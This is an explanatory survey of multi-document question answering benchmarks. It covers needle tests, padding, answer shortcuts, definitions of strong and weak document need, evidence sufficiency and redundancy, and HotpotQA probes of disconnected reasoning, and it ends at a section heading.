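# Multi-document question answering benchmarks in which every document is needed

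## How models can answer without reading most of the input

A multi-document question answering benchmark tests language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each item consists of several documents, a question about them and a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers count as correct. The model receives the documents and the question and writes an answer, and a scoring procedure compares that answer with the reference. Some makers also require that each question be impossible to answer without reading every document, because a reader could pass many earlier tests with long inputs after looking at very little of the text.

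*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), an early collection of long-text tests, describes each example as a triple (I, C, A) of an input I (here the question), a context C (the documents) and an answer A. The question and answer are usually short, so nearly all the length is in C. Bai, Lv and colleagues mostly scored question answering by how many words the model's answer shares with the reference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark Loong in *Leave No Document Behind*, thought word overlap too unreliable and had GPT-4 mark each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy, invented content and completeness. They report the average score and the perfect rate, which is the share of questions with full marks.

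Models read text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate in *You don't need long context* (2026) that *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* about 753,000. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's 2026 model GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million, which is large enough for *War and Peace*. A model can accept text without using all of it, and long-document benchmarks are supposed to measure how much it uses.

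Suppose the documents are the annual reports of ten companies, each 10,000 tokens long, and the question is how many people the seventh company employed at the end of the year. The evidence, meaning the passage in the supplied documents from which the answer follows, is one line of the seventh report. The other nine reports are distractors, meaning they contain no evidence for this question. A model that finds the right report and ignores the remaining 90,000 tokens gets the same score as a model that carefully reads all 100,000.

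In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program splits the documents into passages and gives the model only the few that best match the question. With this method, the model would very likely answer the employee question correctly without receiving most of the input.

### Needles in haystacks

The first widely used tests of long inputs resembled the employee question, but their evidence had even less connection to the surrounding text. In 2023, Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key in filler text and asked the model to report it. The filler, which *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return* (2024) reproduces, was a few repeated sentences beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue."

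The version that caught on was *Needle In A Haystack*, which Kamradt (2023) released in November of that year. The tester places a random fact (the needle) in the middle of a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this at different needle depths and haystack lengths. Greg Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the question was what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. Another model marks the answer. In *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, the version in the UK government's test collection Inspect Evals, marks run from 1 for an unrelated answer to 10 for a fully accurate one. The marking model does not get the haystack, because marking does not require it.

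These tests were hard at first. Kamradt ran GPT-4 at 15 lengths and 15 depths, and according to the slides in *LLM Context Length Testing*, its recall began to fall in long texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model with a 200,000-token window, got steadily worse as the text grew. Both results were useful to people working with long documents, such as someone uploading a contract, because a model might miss a clause in the first half.

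By the following spring most models could find the needle, but this guaranteed little about how they would do on other long-input tasks. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some tasks were harder needle tests, and others required tracing a chain of variables or finding the most common words in a long list. Almost all the models were close to perfect on the plain needle test. On the full set, the average of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.5% at 4,000 tokens to 66.6% at 128,000, and GPT-4's fell from 96.6% to 81.2%. The average of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed, so the drop was not inevitable, but a perfect needle score did not predict which models would avoid it.

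In a needle test, the needle and the question share distinctive words, so a model can find the needle by matching them. The answer comes directly after the matching words, and *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) points out that models learn this kind of copying easily. One prompt, given in full in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), even supplies the first words of the answer, leaving the model to complete the sentence. Needle tests also don't require a model to combine information from different sentences. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues note in *OOLONG* (2025) that one could solve such a test almost trivially by showing a model each sentence separately and asking whether it contains the needle.

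Belcak and colleagues came close to running that experiment in 2026. They stored the haystacks, of 16,000 to roughly 500,000 tokens, as files and let models search them with ordinary text commands. The commands scanned whole files, but only the matching excerpts reached the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol both scored 100% this way, compared with 60% and 80% when they received the full text. Over the 125 questions, Claude read about 0.8 million tokens of new input, compared with 14.8 million for the full text, and GPT read about 0.2 million, compared with 13.5 million. The comparison somewhat favors the search method, because the longest haystacks could not fit in Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. The perfect scores still show that a system can pass the test when its model reads only about a twentieth of the input or less.

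A model that gets the full text and finds the needle at every depth can evidently reach any position in its window, and a model that cannot do so will struggle with anything harder. But a good needle score doesn't show whether the model could have used the rest of the text, because the answer didn't depend on it.

### Padding

Needle tests are artificial, so some researchers started from real questions instead. They took large existing sets of questions about short passages and lengthened the passages with irrelevant text, which is known as padding.

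Bai and colleagues built LongBench's multi-document questions in a typical way, starting with three existing English question sets. Each question came with two to four supporting paragraphs from Wikipedia and several distracting ones. They replaced these paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia passages around them, put the supporting passages in first, added distracting passages until the input reached a maximum length, and shuffled the order. In RULER, Hsieh and colleagues similarly placed the paragraphs containing the answer among random paragraphs from the same question set. For its single-document questions, *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mixes one relevant article with random ones until the total is just under a chosen length, such as 128,000 tokens.

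Padding existing questions with irrelevant text takes little effort, requires no new answers, and lets testers measure the effect of length alone by asking the same sort of question at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. But the evidence stays the same size as the input grows. If a question needs 400 tokens of evidence, that is 10% of a 4,000-token input and about 0.3% of a 128,000-token one. A padded test therefore measures how well a model ignores irrelevant text, which is a useful skill but nearly the opposite of using the whole input.

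Training data can also require only a small part of the input. *LongForge* (2026) examined seven datasets used to train models on long texts, drawing 1,000 samples from each, and found that only 12.1% of a document's chunks yielded any evidence. In the dataset with the longest documents, the figure was 2.5%. Models trained on such data practice picking out a few fragments, however long the text is.

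As for the tests, Bertsch and colleagues compared several long-context benchmarks on whether a model must use the full input. They judged that it never must in BABILong, which scatters short facts through novels, and that in RULER it must only for some tasks. (RULER's word-counting tasks are among the better candidates, since a word's frequency depends on the whole list.)

### Four shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using all the evidence that the question's author meant it to require. Needle tests and padded questions leave most of the input irrelevant by design. Shortcuts are more awkward, because they also turn up in questions whose authors thought they had made every document count. The main ones are these:

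- One document suffices, although the question appears to draw on several.
- The model recalls the answer from its training data and needs no documents.
- The model guesses the answer from its type, for example by choosing the likeliest of a few possible categories.
- The last option follows by elimination once the model has settled all the others.

Wang and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks, arguing that if the evidence is in a single document, a model may overlook the others and still answer. Question writers can easily make this mistake. For example, if a question asks which of two companies opened a factory abroad in 2024, a reader who finds the announcement in one report can answer without reading the other.

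Models answer from memory more often than one might expect. For *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 3,506 candidate questions about long incident reports and lesser-known novels. A no-document probe, which asks each question without the documents, eliminated 38% of them. After all the checks, including one for questions that a single clue could settle, 481 remained. The probe cannot distinguish memory from lucky guessing, so the 38% probably includes both, but this hardly matters for the test because neither involves reading.

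Yang and colleagues likewise drop questions on which a model scores above a threshold without any text. Another option is to keep the questions and measure how much of the score depends on the context. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes asking the same questions with and without the context and reporting the share of accuracy lost without it. If a model gets 80% with the documents and 60% without them, only a quarter of its score depends on having the documents.

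As the input grows, a model can also start answering from memory even though it has the documents. When Hsieh and colleagues padded questions for Yi-34B, an open model that accepts 200,000 tokens, its accuracy fell toward its level with no documents, and some of its answers matched the ones it gave without them.

Guessing from the type of answer is easiest in multiple-choice tests. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models do better than chance when they see only the options. One of its examples lists a soda can with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model can pick the can because it is the only drink. It can also infer from the list that the missing question must be about recycling. *BenchMarker* describes this as less of a problem, since the model is then answering something like the intended question. The distinction matters little for a benchmark about long documents, because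 the model skips the documents either way.

Guessing can also score points on questions without answer options, though the problem is milder. Bertsch and colleagues built a guessing procedure to see how it would score on their own counting tasks. It picks a label at random when the answer is one of several labels, and divides the number of items by the number of labels when the answer is a count. Their scoring gives 0.75 of a point to a count that is off by one and about 0.56 to one that is off by two, so a sensible guess can get a fair amount of credit.

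A model can use elimination whenever it must match two lists. In one of Loong's tasks, the model is given the facts of several court cases and, separately, their outcomes, and must pair them. With five cases, a model that pairs four correctly could get full marks without understanding the fifth, or even looking at it. The task's format makes this possible, but doesn't show how often models benefit from it.

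### Spreading the evidence

An alternative to filtering out bad questions one at a time is to write questions that need every document. If the question about the ten annual reports were instead which company employed the most people, every report would contain part of the evidence, because any of the ten numbers could be the largest. The nine reports that were distractors for the original question would no longer be distractors, even though their text is the same.

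If a question asks which of ten companies is the largest, a model that skips one company's report at random will still answer correctly nine times out of ten, so the sense in which every document is "needed" has to be defined carefully. Asking for all ten companies in order of size would make a lucky answer much rarer. Benchmarks of this kind spread the evidence over the documents so that a model cannot skip any of them and still be sure of the answer. Wang and colleagues built Loong on this principle, under the motto "leave no document behind".

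## What it means for a document to be needed

One can test whether a question q needs one of its documents D1, ..., Dn by removing that document and asking what a perfect reader could conclude from the rest. The perfect reader makes no mistakes, has no outside knowledge of the subject, and knows that a document is missing.

A question does not need a document if the other documents settle the answer without it. If they don't, the reader can still try to answer from what is left. The document is strongly needed if that answer would be wrong or impossible to state. It is weakly needed if the answer might still be right, but only by luck, because the reader could no longer be sure of it. The two labels are this report's own. Researchers have studied both situations under other names, usually without separating them.

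### Five annual reports

Suppose the annual reports of companies A to E give revenues of 12, 7, 31, 18 and 9 million dollars, and every question is clearly about these five companies.

Their total revenue is 77. Leaving out A's report gives 65, and leaving out one of the others gives 70, 46, 59 or 68, so every report is strongly needed. Every report is also strongly needed to list the revenues in order, because the list is one entry short if any report is missing.

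The maximum is 31. Removing C's report changes the reader's answer to 18, but removing any one of the other four leaves it at 31. A reader who skipped E's report would still answer correctly but couldn't rule out that E had earned 40, so E's report is weakly needed, as are those of A, B and D.

Three companies earned more than 10 million. Removing A, C or D lowers the count to two, while removing B or E leaves it at three.

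Whether a document is strongly or weakly needed depends on the figures as well as the type of question. If B had earned nothing, the total would be the same without B's report. A reader can't tell which reports are only weakly needed without reading them, so weak need is no reason to skip a document. Still, a reader who skips a weakly needed document will often answer correctly.

Deleting documents one at a time and checking whether the correct answer changes detects only strong need. *TRACE* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard for questions about long videos. It calls a question "evidence-closed" if removing any one of its evidence intervals leaves at least two answer options compatible with the remaining intervals. An interval therefore counts as needed even if a viewer could skip it and still guess right. For counting questions, however, the evidence consists only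 of the intervals in which the event happens. The rest of the video is weakly needed too, because a viewer would have to watch it to know that the event didn't happen again.

The text equivalent is a question such as how many datasets in a collection of papers serve a certain purpose. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe this as having to "find all" where ordinary question answering only has to "find one". They define the answer as the union of the matches in every chunk. In their benchmark, evidence can make up as little as 0.85% of the collection, so nearly all the text is weakly needed, because any chunk might have held a match even though most did not. A search program that returns a fixed number of passages misses any match outside those passages, and the model cannot recover it by reasoning over the ones it received.

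### What a skipped document costs

A reader who skips k of n documents at random answers a maximum question correctly with probability (n − k)/n, the chance of having read the document with the largest value. Someone who reads 6 of 11 documents therefore gets about 55% of maximum questions right, but gets sum questions wrong unless the skipped values are zero or errors happen to cancel.

Counting questions fall in between. If 3 of the 11 documents match the condition, the reader gets the right count only if all three are among the six it read, which has a probability of 6/11 × 5/10 × 4/9, or about 12%. If only one document matches, the probability is again 55%. The more documents match, the less likely a reader that skips some is to count correctly.

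The table below applies this to the five reports, for a reader who skips one at random and answers from the other four without guessing what the skipped one said.

| Question type | Example | Answer | Which reports are needed | Right after one random skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What was D's revenue? | 18 | D strongly, the others not at all | 4 in 5, and the reader notices the gap |
| Maximum | Which company earned most? | C | C strongly, the others weakly | 4 in 5, and the reader cannot tell |
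| Filter | Which companies earned over 10? | A, C, D | A, C and D strongly, B and E weakly | 2 in 5 |
| Count | How many earned over 10? | 3 | A, C and D strongly, B and E weakly | 2 in 5, otherwise one too low |
| Sum | What did they earn together? | 77 | All strongly | Never |
| List | What are the revenues, in order? | 7, 9, 12, 18, 31 | All strongly | Never |
| Grouping | Which earned under 10, 10 to 20, over 20? | B, E; A, D; C | All strongly | Never, one company is missing |
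| Matching | Which of five unsigned letters to shareholders belongs to which report? | Five pairs | None alone, any two together | Always, by elimination |
| Chain | What did A's main supplier earn? (A's report names D.) | 18 | A and D strongly, the others not at all | 3 in 5 |

Loong's task types (locating, comparing, clustering and following chains) mostly correspond to one or more of these rows.

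Careless reading does equal harm to a lookup and a maximum, but answering them reliably takes different amounts of reading. A reader looking up D's revenue can stop after finding it, while a reader looking for the maximum has to check every document. Filters and counts also differ in a way the table doesn't show. A reader who misses D and wrongly includes E still gets the correct count of three, but a filter question asks for the names, so the answer would reveal both mistakes.

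Guessing improves some of these odds. If the question asks for the company names in order of revenue, a reader who has skipped one report can guess which of the five places the missing name belongs in and will be right about one time in five. Partial credit also helps. Under the scoring rule that Bertsch and colleagues use for counts, a reader who skips one of the five reports averages 0.85 on the count question.

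In a chain, the reader needs one document to know where to look next. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence by its breadth, the number of passages required, and its depth, the number of steps that depend on an earlier step. The sum over five reports has breadth 5 and depth 0. The supplier question has breadth 2 and depth 1. A chain needs all five reports only if each of the first four leads to the next, which gives it a depth of 4. Even then, a reader may recognize the last report without following the links to it, a shortcut that *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls disconnected reasoning.

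### Sufficient evidence

Formal work on this subject mostly starts from sufficiency, meaning whether a set of documents is enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. The reader may combine facts but may not assume connections that the text doesn't state. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to say where Bob was born, unless the text adds that she is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

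The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it while deciding whether to respond. This causes a problem for questions about a whole collection. If the question is "which company earned the most?" and the reader has four of the five reports, C is a plausible answer and nothing shows that a fifth report exists, so the four reports would arguably count as sufficient. A reader can notice that a document is missing only if the question names the companies or at least gives their number.

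Documents can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) gives the example of a question about how long a delivery took. The answer, five days, requires two dates, and several records can be about the delivery without giving both.

Zhang (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, calculates whether a set of documents is sufficient to answer a question. Each question has a set of rules for deriving new facts from combinations of other facts. One starts with the facts stated in the documents, applies the rules until they produce nothing new, and checks whether the answer is among the results. The full set of stated and derived facts is called the Horn closure. For example, the rule for deciding which of two films came out first requires both release dates. Finding out when someone's mother died requires a chain of steps, because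 the reader has to identify the mother before looking up the date.

Finding the sum of the five revenues and finding their maximum both logically require all five reports, because in each case the five facts jointly yield the answer. Strong and weak need differ only in how often a reader who lacks one of the facts still gets the right answer.

### Redundancy

If two documents state the same fact, the reader needs at least one of them to answer the question, but neither in particular. The rule is then "a or b yields c" rather than "a and b yield c". Zhang proves that a procedure cannot distinguish these rules if it sees only which facts contribute to which others, one pair at a time. A diagram with an arrow from each document to the answer would therefore not show whether the reader needs all the documents or any one of them.

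Documents can be redundant without repeating each other's text. If the question is whether all five companies earned more than 10 million, and B's report and E's each show that the answer is no, then no single report is needed. A reader who opens B's first can stop there. Questions about "any" or "every" often have this redundancy when one example is enough to answer them.

Matching is another case, since the last pair follows by elimination if each letter belongs to exactly one report. An extra letter that belongs to no report would make the last pair uncertain.

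In fact-checking, too, a claim may have several independent sets of supporting evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, look for groups that fully support a claim, contain nothing redundant and are as small as possible. In their example, passages 1 and 3 are redundant with each other and passage 2 supplies the rest, so passages 1 and 2 form one group and passages 2 and 3 another. Only passage 2 is in both groups, so it is the only one needed to support the claim. In general, a document is needed to answer a question exactly when every sufficient set of documents contains it. All of the documents are needed exactly when the full set is the only sufficient one.

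Li and colleagues show that finding the smallest groups is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case when there are many passages. Checking that a question needs all its documents is much easier. If removing one document takes away a necessary fact, removing more can't bring it back, so it is enough to remove them one at a time. For 11 documents, that takes 11 checks instead of one for each of the 2,048 possible subsets.

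This reasoning assumes the documents don't contradict each other. If a sixth document corrected C's revenue to 16, the five original reports would no longer be enough, and the maximum would be D's 18. Joren and colleagues count contradictory contexts as insufficient, and Zhang's system can decline to answer when documents give conflicting values.

Redundancy is common in practice. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long PDF files, where earlier annotators had marked the evidence for each question. In 19.5% of the test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked passages, stated just as precisely. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. These figures are probably underestimates, because two human reviewers checked 15 of the questions that supposedly had no copies and found copies for 2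 of them. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that people are good at finding one valid set of evidence but bad at finding them all.

Yuan and colleagues then hid evidence from four models, using questions that the models had answered correctly and whose evidence had copies in other passages. When they hid only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they hid every copy they knew of. There were only 25 to 32 such questions per model, but the gap is large for all four. Testing whether an answer depends on a fact therefore requires hiding every copy of it, since hiding one passage only tests whether the answer depends on that passage.

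Copies within a single file, like those in that study, don't affect whether the file is needed, but copies in different files do. Companies' annual reports usually give last year's figures beside this year's, so a question about one company's revenue from 2021 to 2024 may seem to need four reports when those for 2022 and 2024 are enough.

Such cases can also be graded by degree of responsibility, a measure Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in *Responsibility and blame* for questions such as how responsible one voter is for an election result. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter's vote becomes decisive. In a 5–4 vote, every voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.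 By the same formula, two documents that state the same fact each have responsibility 1/2.

Database researchers apply this measure to rows of data. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010), a row has responsibility 1 exactly when removing it alone changes the answer, which corresponds to strong need. *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management* (2025) also allows changes to a row's value. This would bring in weak need, because deleting E's revenue of 9 leaves the maximum at 31, but changing it to 40 raises the maximum to 40.

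### Need and model failure

Both kinds of need depend on the question and its documents, not on whether a given model fails without a document. A model can answer correctly without a needed document, or fail when an unneeded one is removed.

A model can answer a question correctly without a document that the question needs. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some correct answers remained after they dropped the questions that a model could answer with no context, so memory doesn't explain all of them. Partial evidence can narrow the options enough for a good guess. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 17 of 32 questions correctly after Yuan and colleagues hid every known copy of the evidence.

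Removing a document can also make a model fail even when the document contributed nothing to the answer, for instance because the changed input led the model to misread another passage. Failure after a deletion is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the document was needed.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether each passage was needed by giving Claude Opus 5 the evidence for a question, removing one passage at a time, and recording how often the answer became wrong. The rate was between 49% and 67% on the five question sets they generated. When the answer stayed correct, the removed passage may have been redundant, or Claude may have known or inferred the answer, but the rate doesn't distinguish these explanations. Sharma and colleagues note that such results depend on the model used. A model that knows more would probably make the same questions look less dependent on their documents.

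### Documents and tokens

A question can require every document but very little of the text. If five reports are each 10,000 tokens long and each states its revenue in a 30-token line, calculating their total revenue requires all five reports but only 150 of the 50,000 tokens, or 0.3%. A model could get the total right without reading anything else. It could find the lines by searching for the word "revenue", and some agents answer this way after reading a fraction of the text.

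Answering other questions requires much more of each document. A reader would have to go through most of each of the five reports to say which is the most pessimistic. The synthetic part of the benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues requires nearly every token of the input. The input is a long series of short texts, such as reviews, and the questions are about categories that are not labeled, for example how many of the texts are positive. The model has to judge each text itself, and no search term would find the positive ones.

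Video researchers directly measure how much of an input a question needs. In *EgoSchema*, Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023) define a certificate as the smallest set of clips necessary and sufficient to convince a human checker that the answer is correct. The certificate length is the total duration of those clips. For their own questions about three-minute videos, the median is about 100 seconds. Across 15 datasets, they found that certificate length was only weakly related to video length, so a benchmark can have long inputs and still need only a few seconds of them. *VideoOdyssey* (2026) compares 17 other video benchmarks by certificate length and reports an average of 16 minutes for its own visual questions. The questions by Liu and colleagues need all of their evidence intervals, which make up 13.7% of the video on average.

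The same measure would work for text, where the certificate for the sum of the five revenues is about 150 tokens. The certificate's length depends on what the checker may assume. In an example from Mangalam and colleagues, the checker has to assign a ten-second clip of someone skiing to one of 400 activities. If the checker knows that each clip shows only one activity, a fraction of a second is enough. Otherwise, the checker would have to watch all ten seconds to exclude the other 399. In a matching task, the rule that each letter belongs to exactly one report shortens the certificate in the same way.

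### Aggregation load

The number of documents or tokens needed does not measure how much work remains once the reader has found the evidence. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures this work for questions about an AI agent's log of past actions. It defines a question's aggregation load as the number of events that its answer combines. In a log of 150 steps, a question about one action may have a load of 1, while a question about how often each kind of action occurred has a load of 150. An item counts once for each quantity it is used to compute. In the five-report example, the lookup has a load of 1, the chain 2 and the sum 5.

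Yang and colleagues use load to separate two kinds of failure. The evidence may not reach the model, which they call a failure of access, or the model may receive it and combine it wrongly. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, received all 150 steps of one log and still miscounted five of the eight kinds of action. In a controlled test on 20 logs that the model could see in full, it counted correctly every time when the answer combined 14 events on average, but 80% of the time when the average was 53. Access was the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the counting.

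Load does not count documents that are only weakly needed. The question "How many companies earned more than 10 million?" has a load of 3 because three of the five reports match, but the reader has to check all five. The load would still be 3 if the reader had to check a thousand reports to find the only three that match.

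## Experiments that withheld evidence from short questions

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested whether questions written from several paragraphs needed all of them. They gave models or people only part of the evidence, and these readers could often still answer more than half of the questions. The inputs were only about a thousand words long, so the results reflect how people had written the questions rather than the difficulty of reading long text.

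### How crowd workers wrote HotpotQA

Most of the experiments used the 112,779 questions about Wikipedia that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected for *HotpotQA*. They looked for pairs of articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other. A crowd worker saw the two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. To say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, for instance, a reader has to learn from one paragraph that he is Thom Yorke and find his date of birth in another. Yorke is the bridge between the paragraphs, so researchers call these bridge questions. About a quarter of the questions instead compare two similar things, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?"

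In the standard version of the test, the model receives the worker's two paragraphs and eight distractors, which a search program picks because they share words with the question.

Yang and colleagues knew that some questions would need only one paragraph. They advised against comparisons such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", which can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, and preferred to ask whether the two bands come from the same country. They also checked samples from the workers who wrote the most questions. If nearly all the questions in a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they kept that worker's questions out of the test set. They then sampled 100 of the remaining development and test questions and judged that about 6% needed only one paragraph.

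### Reading one paragraph at a time

Researchers usually report HotpotQA results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that could not combine paragraphs. It was based on the language model BERT and read each of the ten paragraphs separately with the question. For each paragraph, it proposed an answer and estimated how likely it was that the paragraph contained no answer. Its final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This model scored 67.1, while the best published systems of the time, which could use all ten paragraphs together, scored up to 69.8.

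Min and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on people. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions. For each question, they saw the paragraph that contained the answer and the eight distractors, but not the other, supposedly necessary paragraph that the crowd worker had used to write the question. They scored 82.1, while a separate group with all ten paragraphs scored 87.4.

To find out why, they sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. The last column of the table applies the distinction between strong and weak need to the paragraph without the answer. The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

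| Finding | Share | Example | Is the other paragraph needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question takes both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught? Several universities appear. | Strongly, apart from a blind guess |
| The distractors are too weak | 35% | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the text held one. | Weakly |
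| Part of the question is enough | 26% | Which industrialist, the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? It had one founder. | No |
| One sentence answers it | 8% | When did Poison release a certain album? | No |

69% of the bridge questions did not strictly require both paragraphs, compared with the 6% that Yang and colleagues had estimated for all types of question. Part of the difference is that Min and colleagues took the distractors into account. For example, one question is about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from the other that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it. The crowd worker could not have known this, having seen only the two original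 paragraphs.

The type of thing a question asks for greatly narrows the possible answers. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting with the question word, their model still scored 52.1.

Comparison questions were much harder to answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues classed 45% of them as clearly requiring both paragraphs. One example is "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" On the questions in this class, the single-paragraph model scored 54.5, close to chance for a choice between two names.

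Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence of the input separately against the question and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice, and for 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset whose questions are also supposed to require several Wikipedia documents. These figures probably overstate how many questions such a model could answer, because finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer within it.

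One of the questions in HotpotQA is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is supposed to learn that the family belongs to the Oberoi Group and then find that the group is based in Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can match it to the question without any information about the family.

A model could answer many WikiHop questions without the documents. Chen and Durrett trained a model that was given only the question and the answer options, and it chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that used the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%.

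Min and colleagues tried choosing better distractors. For each question, their single-paragraph model rated 50 candidate paragraphs, and they used the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but training on questions with distractors of this kind raised it to 60.1. Requiring the distractors to be about the same type of thing as the supporting paragraphs, such as people, lowered the score further, to 40.7, but retraining raised it to 58.4. Since retraining recovered most of the loss in both cases, the new distractors had worked mainly because of weaknesses in one particular version of the model.

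### The DiRe probe

A high score from a model that was given only part of the evidence proves that shortcuts exist, but it doesn't show how much models given the full input benefited from them. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues designed a probe to estimate how much of any model's score comes from disconnected reasoning (DiRe).

In their example, a reader has to name the country that became independent when the cold war started. One paragraph dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another says that India became independent in that year. A model using disconnected reasoning picks India without using the date of the cold war, because no other paragraph mentions a country gaining independence at a particular time.

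For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the probe works as follows:

1. Remove one supporting paragraph, give the model the other nine paragraphs, and record its answer and how confident it is.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the other supporting one, and record the model's answer and confidence again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence. The model never sees the two supporting paragraphs together.
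4. Score this answer, and also score the model's answer to the original question with all ten paragraphs. The lower of the two scores counts as disconnected reasoning.

There are three ways to divide three supporting paragraphs into two groups, seven ways to divide four, and 1,023 ways to divide eleven. The probe tries every division and keeps the best result. No division would help it find the total revenue of the five companies in the earlier example, because neither group of reports would add up to 77. But it could find the highest revenue, because the group that includes C's report gives the right answer.

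Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a large language model from 2019, which scored 71.9 on HotpotQA. It could get about 54 of those points through disconnected reasoning, without seeing both supporting paragraphs at once. The remaining 17.5 came from combining facts. A much simpler model from 2018 scored about 12 points less overall but got roughly as many points from combining facts, so most of XLNet's higher score came from disconnected reasoning.

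Two checks make this estimate more credible. The probe removes a paragraph from the input, and the models never saw such inputs in training, so their answers might change for that reason alone. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also tested the models after brief training on 1% and 5% of the probe's questions, and the results hardly changed. They also built a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not combine facts. The probe correctly attributed nearly all of this model's score to disconnected reasoning.

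The share depends on the model and how it was trained. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, ran the probe on four HotpotQA systems with scores between 71.7 and 76.2. Disconnected reasoning accounted for 44.5 to 50.3 points, which left 26 or 27 points for each system. Two of the systems used networks designed to link facts, but they did no better than the others on this measure. The paper's training method for reducing disconnected reasoning lowered the figure by 5.9 points for one system and by 2 points or less for two others, but raised it by 3.8 for the fourth.

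### Testing whether a model notices missing evidence

A model that doesn't connect the two facts won't detect that one is missing. If the cold war paragraph is removed, it still answers "India", and it may choose a paragraph about a war that began in 1950 as its second supporting paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues based a harder test on this failure, which they called contrastive support sufficiency.

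The experiment replaced each question with three versions. One has both supporting paragraphs, and the other two each lack a different one. The complete version also has an irrelevant paragraph removed, so that a model cannot identify it by counting paragraphs. The model must judge whether the paragraphs in each version are sufficient to answer the question, and must answer it in the complete version. The answer earns no points if any of the three sufficiency judgments is wrong.

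XLNet was trained directly on the divided inputs to measure how high a model could score on each version of the test by disconnected reasoning. It scored 59.8 on the original HotpotQA and 40.7 on the new test.

Requiring a model to get three versions of a question right might lower its score however it reaches its answers. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues gave XLNet three copies of each question, each missing a different irrelevant paragraph, and required it to be right on all three. Its score barely changed. A distractor might also contain the same fact as the removed paragraph, so that a version meant to lack evidence still had enough. People checked 115 questions and found only two such cases.

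The test reduces disconnected reasoning but does not eliminate it, since 40.7 points remain. It also works only if someone has marked the supporting paragraphs for every question, as HotpotQA's crowd workers had.

### Building MuSiQue from single steps

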